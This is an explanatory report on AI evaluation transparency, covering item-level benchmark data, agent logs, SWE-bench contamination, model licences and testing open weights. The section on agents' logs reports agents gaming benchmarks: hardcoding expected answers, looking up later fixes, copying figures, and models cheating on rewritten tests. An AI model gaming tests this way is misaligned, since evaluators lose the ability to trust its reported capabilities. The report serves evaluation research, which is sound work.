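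By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model, excluding the extra cost of agents or failed runs.

The format accepts incomplete records, which is sensible because a stricter one would exclude most of what labs have published. The hosting service or platform is missing from 98% of the rows. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers seldom include item-level data. When two valid results conflict, the database keeps both, so it holds both of LLaMA 65B's scores, each with the name of the software that produced it.

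Batzner and colleagues tried out the database in four case studies. One looked at the software that turns a model into an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on CocoaBench with each of two such programs, but one run cost $111 and the other $166. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%.

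In another study, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5.47 in one program and 8.79 in another, although its total error was the same in both. The first program divided the error by the number of tokens, and the second by the number of words. A buyer who saw both figures labelled only "perplexity" might have thought that one version of the model was much worse.

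One study repeated 14 of Stanford's tests on three older models and compared the answers one by one. On a task about matching product listings, the original and repeat runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a common data-handling program had put the products in a different order before the test picked its sample. The codes in `sample_hash` revealed the mismatch, which a comparison by question number would have missed.

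On a reasoning test, one model's official score was zero because all its recorded answers were blank. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model could not reason. On a third test, the scores agreed about 92% of the time, which is reasonable for a test that samples answers at random.

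The last study estimated the difficulty of individual questions in three benchmarks. The puzzles in Wordle Arena were generally harder than the science questions in GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty, so Wordle Arena will probably remain useful for longer.

### Faulty questions and misleading tests

The researchers who argued in April for item-level data also built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. They searched it for faulty questions with methods that designers of school exams have used for decades.

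One method measures the correlation, from −1 to 1, between models' results on a particular question and their results on the rest of the test. For one MMLU question it was 0.84, so the question separated strong models from weak ones very well. For two others it was close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. The answer key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the question may test something else. An expert has to examine the question to find out, because the correlation doesn't identify the cause.

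MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had a smaller share of these weak questions, as its designers intended. But some remained even after expert review, and many of its questions had become too easy for the 72 recent models in the analysis.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark is supposed to test basic deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right. Every question with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. A test of deduction alone would not separate questions by their answers, so a model's score depends partly on which animals it tends to name. It might choose "wolf", for instance, because wolves are associated with fear.

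The same kind of analysis gave more reassuring results on MMLU-Pro. The questions grouped more by the type of thinking they required, such as multi-step calculation or factual recall, than by school subject. This fits the designers' aim of testing reasoning. The evidence is weaker than for bAbI because GPT-5 suggested the group labels, which the researchers then revised. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also acknowledges that many of the 72 models share training data and ancestors, so they do not count as 72 independent samples.

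### What agents' logs reveal

An agent may take hundreds of steps before a program checks the final result, and it can reach the right result in the wrong way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that looked up a bug's fix in the project's later history, agents that wrote the expected answer directly into the code, and agents that copied figures from a text file instead of running the program that produces them. Logs can also show that an agent ran out of time, in which case a small gain in speed may look like a large gain in ability.

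The US standards institute NIST found agents searching the web for walkthroughs of Cybench, a hacking benchmark. In at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, the agent solved the task by cheating. That is too little to change most comparisons, but the rate depends heavily on the test. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic rewrote common benchmarks so that models could solve them only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

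Logs can reveal mistakes made by the people running a test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested an agent from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After testing was finished, an automated search of the logs showed that the agent's prompt contained real questions from the test, and the agent's results were removed.

Logs can also contain errors. In many tests, the grader replays the correct actions to find the result the agent should have reached. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, in 68% of 2,334 airline records from the same leaderboard, the software had added the grader's actions to the list of the agent's actions. Anyone reading those records would credit the agent with steps it never took. Rescoring the same finished runs of τ²-bench, TAU-bench's successor, changed airline scores by −7 to +2.5 points and lowered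 telecom scores by up to 82 points, because the grading rules or the simulated environment had changed. A lab that releases its logs should therefore also release the version of the grader it used.

### How SWE-bench Verified leaked

The main argument against publishing test questions is that they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This problem, called contamination, affected SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects and which labs used for more than a year to advertise their models' coding ability.

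On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the task did not describe. That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

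The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what each had memorised about a task. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for hints. The experiment is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

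OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 of the 731 public tasks faulty. Some of the tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

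Both audits required the tasks, the tests, the correct solutions and the models' attempts. Publishing the tasks and solutions also made the contamination possible.

Outsiders can rarely determine whether a particular model was trained on a test. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers disclose only part of their training data. According to the 2025 transparency index, no company adequately reports the overlap between its training data and its tests.

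### Dangerous, private and commercial material

Some test questions are harmful in themselves. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert questions about making one. A lab should not publish those questions or the answer key, which is even more harmful.

Publishing agents' logs can expose sensitive information. An agent working on a real task may open emails, customer records or a company's private code, and may print a password. Removing all this from thousands of long logs is slow, and one missed password can do real damage. A full log may also reveal the lab's own prompts and tools, or enough of the model's reasoning for a rival to train on. The dataset's licence may forbid republishing the questions.

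### Protecting the test

Labs and benchmark designers have several ways to limit the damage, and each leaves outsiders with less to check or depends on someone's cooperation.

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Only the scores | Nobody outside can find faulty questions |
| Delayed release | Everything, after a fixed period | A newer model may have replaced the one in question |
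| Marker string | Everything, at once | It works only if developers look for it |
| Partial sample | The quality of typical questions | Rare faults stay hidden |
| Access for vetted researchers | Everything, for a few people | Everyone else must trust them |

A private test set gives the best protection against contamination, but testing a closed-weight model through its API still sends the questions to the developer or its hosting partner. A private set is most useful alongside a public one of the same difficulty. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests comparing a model's scores on the two, because a model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the private ones.

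The private questions might be harder, so it helps to test a model that predates the benchmark. If it shows the same gap, memorization is probably not the cause. Both sets also need to be large, because they contain different questions, which rules out a paired comparison. If a model scores 85% on 500 public questions and 78% on 500 private ones, the gap is 7 points, plus or minus 4.8.

A marker string, or "canary", is a random sequence of characters that a benchmark's designers put in each of its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model assigns the string a much higher probability than other random strings, it has probably seen the benchmark. Outsiders need the model's probabilities for this check, and closed labs don't always provide them. The string is easily lost when someone copies a question to another site. BIG-bench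 carried a canary, but OpenAI still accidentally used the benchmark in training GPT-4.

When a lab releases only a sample of a test's questions, how it chooses them matters more than how many it releases. A lab that picks its own examples can pick good ones, so the sample should be random. A random sample of 50 will almost certainly include a faulty question if 10% of the test's questions are faulty, but it has a 60% chance of including none if only 1% are.

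Benchmark designers can also protect solutions more tightly than questions. NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request, or making them harder for automated programs to collect. Vetted access suits hazardous questions best, although registering researchers does not remove privacy duties or licence restrictions. Nobody has yet shown how well these arrangements work over several years, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges.

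None of these risks is a good reason to withhold the grades. The calculation that cut the margin from 3.4 points to 1.4 used only a list of which numbered questions each model got right, with no question or answer text. A lab could publish that list even for a test of weapons knowledge, as long as it numbered the questions the same way for both models.

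## Choosing a licence for weights, code and data

Even a lab that publishes everything has to decide what others may do with the files. Copyright normally lets only the owner copy, change or share a work. A licence is the owner's permission for others to do some of these things, usually on conditions. If a lab uploads a dataset without a licence, outsiders can download it but may have no right to reuse it.

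A licence does not require the owner to release anything. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a leading Chinese open-weight model, covers the weights, configuration files, documentation and "inference and training code". People may therefore use any training code that Moonshot releases, but the licence does not require Moonshot to release any.

### Why one release may need several licences

The parts of a release often have different owners. A lab owns the code its staff write, but its training data mostly consist of other people's work. The lab can license its own selection and labels, but not the newspaper articles in the dataset. Test designers may want to let anyone run their test but forbid training on it, which an ordinary software licence does not do.

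Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because a training program, not a person, produces them. If copyright does not cover them, a developer would have to rely on its contract with whoever accepted the licence. That contract would be little help against someone who got the weights from a third party.

The licence on one part of a release can limit the choice of licence for another. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma dataset under a licence that restricted how people could use it, then switched to one that mainly requires attribution. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) says the switch allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

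### MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence is a few sentences long. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, as long as every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and the permission text. It also disclaims all warranties, so a hospital that gets bad advice from an MIT-licensed model will have trouble holding the developer responsible. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) includes most of the same text.

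Apache 2.0 grants similar rights in more detail. Anyone who passes on the work must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. If the work includes a NOTICE file, they must also pass on its attributions.

Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence differ most in how they treat patents. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor lets users use any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that permission. The MIT licence does not mention patents. A court might well decide that permission to use the software implies permission to use the patents that cover it, but a company's lawyers will usually prefer to have this in writing.

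MIT and Apache 2.0 were the two most common licences among the 16,876 applications, models and datasets that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. MIT accounted for 26.5% and Apache 2.0 for 22.2%, but 35.4% had no licence.

Both are permissive licences, so people may release altered versions on other terms if they keep the notices. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes an altered program to share its source code on the same terms. Even copyleft does not require the original owner to publish more, because owners do not need a licence to use their own work.

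### Licences that forbid listed uses

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, prohibit listed uses of a model, such as harassment or making malware. "OpenRAIL" versions allow commercial use and redistribution, while "ResearchRAIL" versions allow only research. McDuff and colleagues analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of those licences restricted behaviour in this way, and 61.5% were ordinary open-source licences.

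The exact wording of a use restriction matters to anyone who tests a model for harmful behaviour. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write an abusive message, to see whether it will refuse, and shows the answer to no one. The licence from BigScience, a research collaboration, forbids using its model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and the researcher has not harassed anyone. But Google's policy for its Gemma models, which McDuff and colleagues also quote, forbids the "generation of content" that may harm people. Read literally, that could cover the test itself. A developer that wants both use restrictions and outside scrutiny should explicitly exempt safety testing.

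Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) combines a list of forbidden uses with commercial terms. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Anyone who distributes the model must include an attribution notice and display "Built with Llama". If they release another model trained on its outputs, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

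### What the newest open-weight models allow

Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter as its models have improved. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under what it called a modified MIT licence, which required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". A year later, Moonshot kept that rule for K3, with the new name, and added a larger one. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with no longer calling the licence "modified MIT" and with describing the model as "open weight" rather than "open source".

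The new rule applies to companies that sell access to models and let customers control the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low" in *Kimi's Tightrope*, since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. A university or an ordinary business can still run K3 for free.

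The rule affects examiners indirectly. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so few researchers have the hardware to run it and most will have to rent access from a hosting company. They will depend on that company's terms of service and its deal with Moonshot, whatever the licence on the weights allows.

K3's licence exempts a cloud company's "internal use", but only if the company does not make the model's outputs available to third parties. If the company's researchers tested K3 and published the model's answers, they would seem to fall outside the exemption and would have to argue that their paper had no commercial purpose.

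Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026 under the same two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Meta now has a similar rule. Its Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model for coding and agents, is free for small companies and researchers. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* says that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement before offering the model or its outputs through an API. Developers may distil smaller models from it. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta also released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek has moved in the opposite direction from Moonshot, towards looser terms. It restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under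 the MIT licence, and Financial Express still describes its models as permissively licensed.

| Licence and example | Run tests | Publish unfavourable results | Alter the model | Share the altered version | Train another model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the licence and notices, and with changed files marked | Yes |
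| OpenRAIL (StarCoder) | Yes, unless the test is itself a forbidden use | Yes | Yes, for permitted uses | Yes, with the same restrictions on use | Yes, but the restrictions may carry over to the new model |
| Llama 3.2 licence | Yes, unless the test is itself a forbidden use | Yes | Yes, for permitted uses | Yes, with the licence and Meta's attribution | Yes, but a released model's name must begin with "Llama" |
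| Kimi K3 licence | Yes, though large hosting companies may need an agreement | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the notices and the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |

The column on unfavourable results is all "yes" because none of these licences has a clause against publishing them.

Developers can also change a licence after release. The Chinese company MiniMax changed the licence label in its M2 model's files from "mit" to "modified-mit" in an edit titled *Update LICENSE*. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion went from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back. Anyone who plans to alter or share a model should save a dated copy of the licence with the weights, in case they later need to show which terms they accepted.

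### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, change it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

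Llama 3.2 and every model under a RAIL licence fail the definition because their licences restrict use. Kimi K3 fails it because large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement. DeepSeek-R1 has a suitable licence but fails because DeepSeek did not describe its training data in enough detail. McDuff and colleagues note that very few models meet the definition. The label can also matter legally, because the EU has a partial exemption for open-source models.

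The rule on data is the most disputed part. The OSI wants developers to release their training data when they can, but accepts a description when they cannot, for instance because the data contain personal information. Critics in the free-software movement compare a model without its data to a program without its source code, because users can run it but cannot see what went into it or rebuild it from scratch.

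The OSI's supporters reply that a strict rule would exclude any model trained on hospital records, even if its makers were open about everything else. Copyright law also differs between countries, so a developer might have the right to train on a text but not to republish it. The comparison with source code is also imperfect, because programmers need the source code to change a program properly, but developers routinely fine-tune a model without seeing its original data.

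The last point is a good one for changing a model but much weaker for studying one. A description of the data might let a skilled team build a similar model, but an examiner can't use it to determine whether a particular test question, or a particular novelist's book, was in the training set. That requires the data or a way to search them. A model can therefore qualify as open source under the OSI's definition and still leave the contamination problem unsolved.

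### Labels without licences

On Hugging Face, a developer can choose a licence by putting a short tag such as "apache-2.0" at the top of the model card. Many never add the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measured how common this is by tracing 124,278 supply chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it, and a GitHub application that uses the model.

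The researchers began with 1.9 million models and kept those that people had shown some interest in and that named their training data. They then searched GitHub for programs that loaded these models, and checked the code to confirm that each program used the model rather than just mentioning it. In 28,724 of the resulting chains of dataset, model and application, all three had labels for permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). The researchers used software to search the files in these chains for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

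| Permissively labelled item | Number checked | No full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than individuals. The 15 most-followed verified Hugging Face organisations in the sample had 462 items, of which only 7 had both. The applications probably did much better because programmers on GitHub are used to adding a LICENSE file, while Hugging Face puts the licence tag on the card.

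The search covered only files with likely names, such as LICENSE and README. In a check, this method found 93.6% of what complete scans found, so the true figures for missing text may be a little lower, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

The legal consequences are less clear than the numbers. Jewitt and colleagues warn of the worst case, in which reuse without the required text may fall outside the licence and leave the user with no permission at all. A court may have little sympathy for a developer that labels its own model "apache-2.0" and then sues someone for relying on that label. But the label grants no permission if the person who applied it did not own the work. The dataset Books3, for example, contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, although the books' authors and publishers had never agreed to it.

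To comply with the MIT licence, a company has to pass on a copyright notice, which it cannot do if the developer never wrote one. Even where a model did have its licence text and notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the notice.

### Restrictions that disappear

An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined whether licence restrictions survive when someone builds a model into an application. It compared the model's licence with the application's across 362,424 links between models and code repositories, and classed the two as incompatible in 128,568 cases (35.5%). In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one.

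The conflict rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own table of compatible licences, including rules for AI licences. The rate fell to 3.2% when they used the table behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1% when they used one from an earlier study. They argue, correctly, that the older tables miss restrictions designed for AI.

But their method may overcount violations. Many applications download the model from Hugging Face, where it still has its original licence, instead of including a copy. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on her own code has not necessarily tried to change the licence on someone else's weights. She may still have to give users a copy of the model's terms, depending on how the model's licence defines distribution. So 35.5% is a reasonable measure of how often applications' licences omit the model's restrictions,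 but not of how often someone has broken the law.

### Following one chain

Wang and colleagues give the example of ML-Mamba, an application on GitHub under the MIT licence. It uses two language models from Hugging Face, both under Apache 2.0. The models were trained on two datasets, `ultrachat_200k` and `ultrafeedback_binarized`, both under MIT.

The MIT licence requires anyone who copies a substantial portion of a dataset released under it to keep its notice. The law is unsettled on whether a trained model contains a "copy" of its training data, so the model's developer may not have to include the notice, but doing so would take a minute and remove doubt about compliance.

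At the second step, Apache 2.0 applies to anyone who passes on the models. If ML-Mamba's author only loads them by name, each user gets them from Hugging Face under Apache 2.0. If the author packages the weights with the application, the package must also include the Apache text and notices. The application's MIT licence would cover the author's code but not change the terms for the weights.

Wang and colleagues count mixing MIT and Apache 2.0 as a potential conflict because the two licences differ on patents and attribution, but programmers routinely combine them and keep each component's notices. Mild cases like this help explain why the study found a conflict in 52% of supply chains. The researchers reported 60 of the conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 when the paper came out. The other 49 reports may still be right, since developers may not have answered.

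The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers so that programs can compare their meanings, has an Apache 2.0 label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the model's 21 declared training datasets, nine had no declared licence and three had share-alike licences, which require derivative works to keep the same terms. The model's label shows none of this, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use the model.

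In that study, 62.3% of 232,270 chains passed through at least one item with no declared licence. A few popular datasets accounted for most of these chains. ImageNet-1K, for example, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one.

These audits are good evidence that a buyer cannot rely on a model's licence label. They do not show how many users have lost their rights, because that depends on questions courts have not settled. The two 2026 audits by Jewitt and colleagues cover only the models on Hugging Face that declare their training data, about 7% of the total, and the rest could be better or worse.

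None of the audits tested whether bad paperwork hinders scrutiny. The duties to keep notices mostly apply to people who pass a model on, so they affect a researcher who downloads one, tests it and publishes the scores less than a company that ships it in a product. Researchers also wouldn't learn more about a model from better paperwork. A lab could pass the audit by uploading its weights with a perfect MIT licence and copyright notice, without disclosing how it trained or tested them.

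### Do use restrictions work?

Developers have a sensible reason to restrict use. A developer may want hospitals and students to use its language model, but not people who write malware. Without use restrictions, a cautious developer might not release the weights at all. A restriction also gives the developer grounds to complain or sue if it finds someone misusing the model. The French government's digital regulation centre, PEReN, favours very open models whose licences do not allow unethical use.

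There is also demand for such licences. McDuff and colleagues built a website that helps developers write them, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. About half of the users added clauses of their own choosing to the compulsory ones.

Critics object that use restrictions conflict with the freedom to use software for any purpose, that vague clauses may put off legitimate users, and that courts have hardly tested these restrictions. A licence is also unlikely to deter criminals. Developers can still hope to influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but only if the terms reach those companies and someone notices violations.

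A model's licence terms often do not reach the people who use applications built on it. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications in the 2026 study that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence from their labels, so their users may never learn that the restrictions exist. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advise owners who need compliance to use contracts or to control who can download the model.

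Hardly anyone seems to be checking how people use restricted models. McDuff and colleagues support licences that restrict use, but describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". A scan of public code can reveal that an application uses a restricted model, but usually not whether the application is used to help doctors or harass people. Researchers are working on fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its outputs. Even if these become reliable, they will show where a model came from more easily than how it is being used.

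In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, two of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, described in a paper how they had adapted Meta's Llama 13B into a military chatbot by training it on 100,000 records of military conversations. This is one of the best-known licence breaches, and it came to light because of the paper. A group that kept its work secret would have been much harder to catch. Meta told Reuters that its terms forbade military use, but, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* points out, it had little power to stop people running the model on their own servers in another country.

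Moonshot took a different approach to misuse with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from its training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The reduction is modest, and a skilled attacker could try to train the ability back in. But the reduction affects everyone who downloads the weights, including people who never read the licence.

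## Examining a model whose weights are public

How much an examiner can find out about a model depends on whether she has only API access, the weights, or the weights with the training data and code. The licence sets out what she may do with the model.

| Access | Questions an examiner can answer | Questions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Can the model do this task at all? How does the service behave today? | Would the same test give the same result next year? Does the answer come from the model or from software around it? |
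| Weights | Does the developer's score hold up on an identical copy? What happens inside the model as it answers? How does further training change it? | What data did the developer use? Why did the model learn this behaviour? |
| Weights, training data and code | Does this sentence appear in the training data? Which examples taught the model this behaviour? Would it behave differently without them? | What did the developer find in private tests? How do other people use the model? |

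### Testing through an API

With API access alone, evaluators can prove that a model can do something. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests from July 2026, when Moonshot had launched K3 but not yet released its weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart and part of NIST.

The testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. That success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone gives it a way in. The testers could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

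Lasting conclusions are harder to draw from a model studied through an API. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers change hosted models and eventually withdraw them. Researchers tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, and some scores changed by as much as 60% between the two months. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI no longer offers either version of that model.

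A hosted product may also give the model hidden instructions, web search or a calculator, so a researcher testing its arithmetic may be measuring the calculator rather than the model. Fully closed services also return only text. A doctor who wants to know the probability the model assigned to its diagnosis can only ask for it, and the number it writes in reply need not match the one it calculated.

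### Running an identical copy

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware. CAISI checked that the copy worked properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a science test. It then compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, some of which DeepSeek had not reported and two of which were not public.

By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI had already abandoned, V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, where V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

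The estimate of eight months comes from a formula that designers of school exams also use:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task where V4 has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance.

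As a US government body, CAISI has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, but it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. Anyone with enough hardware can also repeat the public tests on the same weights, though not PortBench.

Running a copy also helps examiners distinguish a model's behaviour from that of the developer's service. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that, in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as American models did, even when the testers used downloaded weights. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused that result. NIST later tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so an examiner who tested it only in English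 would have missed most of the censorship.

The public does not always get these results quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### gpt-oss

Outsiders have also extensively tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which come in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured the speed, memory use and energy use of the smaller model and two others, with 32 and 34 billion weights, on a single chip. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found that the smaller gpt-oss model used 2.6 times less energy per answer than the larger one. Developers rarely publish such figures, but anyone who runs the model can measure them.

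Meta tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a comparison for its own Code World Model. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b solved 64.3% of the easy hacking tasks in Cybench and none of the hard ones. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy instead of attempting the attack, so the zero may partly reflect reluctance rather than inability.

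None of these tests can show what gpt-oss was trained on. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that OpenAI's model card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". So if gpt-oss scores well on a public science test, an outsider cannot check whether the questions were in its training data.

### Looking inside a model and training it further

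As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Many traits seem to correspond to particular directions in these numbers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions for traits like flattery and a tendency to make things up, and used them to predict how fine-tuning on a given dataset would change a model's personality. This kind of work can't be done through an ordinary API, which does not return activations.

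Outsiders can also measure the effect of further training. DeepSeek could run its reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released that model's weights. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same base model did much worse than DeepSeek's on the school mathematics competition.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

An examiner who has the training data can look for the source of a model's answer. OLMoTrace searches the data behind the Allen Institute's OLMo models for long passages that match the model's answer word for word. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it traced a Chinese sentence to the fine-tuning data. The sentence was about a woman who reads about technology and psychology and takes programming classes.

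A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that they caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents. Influence functions address this by estimating how much an answer would change if one training example counted slightly more. The results are only estimates, and producing them can take a lot of computation. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which looked for the training examples that affect how confident a model says it is, used about 642 hours of chip time. It mainly used OLMo models because their data are public.

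The most convincing test is to change the data and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri did this with OLMo 2 in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They compared versions of the model from before and after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. OLMo 2's preference training used 378,341 such pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri found that the later version complied with a harmful request about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, and hardly ever without one. Standard safety tests would probably miss this because their prompts contain only the harmful request.

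To find the cause, they ran the answers through the earlier version and recorded its average activations:

b = activations for the later version's answer − activations for the earlier version's answer

d = activations for the preferred answer in a training pair − activations for the rejected one

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a training pair pushes the model in the same direction as the change in its behaviour. Some of the pairs that matched the harmful behaviour marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal. These pairs got into the data by accident. The Allen Institute had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o sometimes gave the harmful answer the higher grade.

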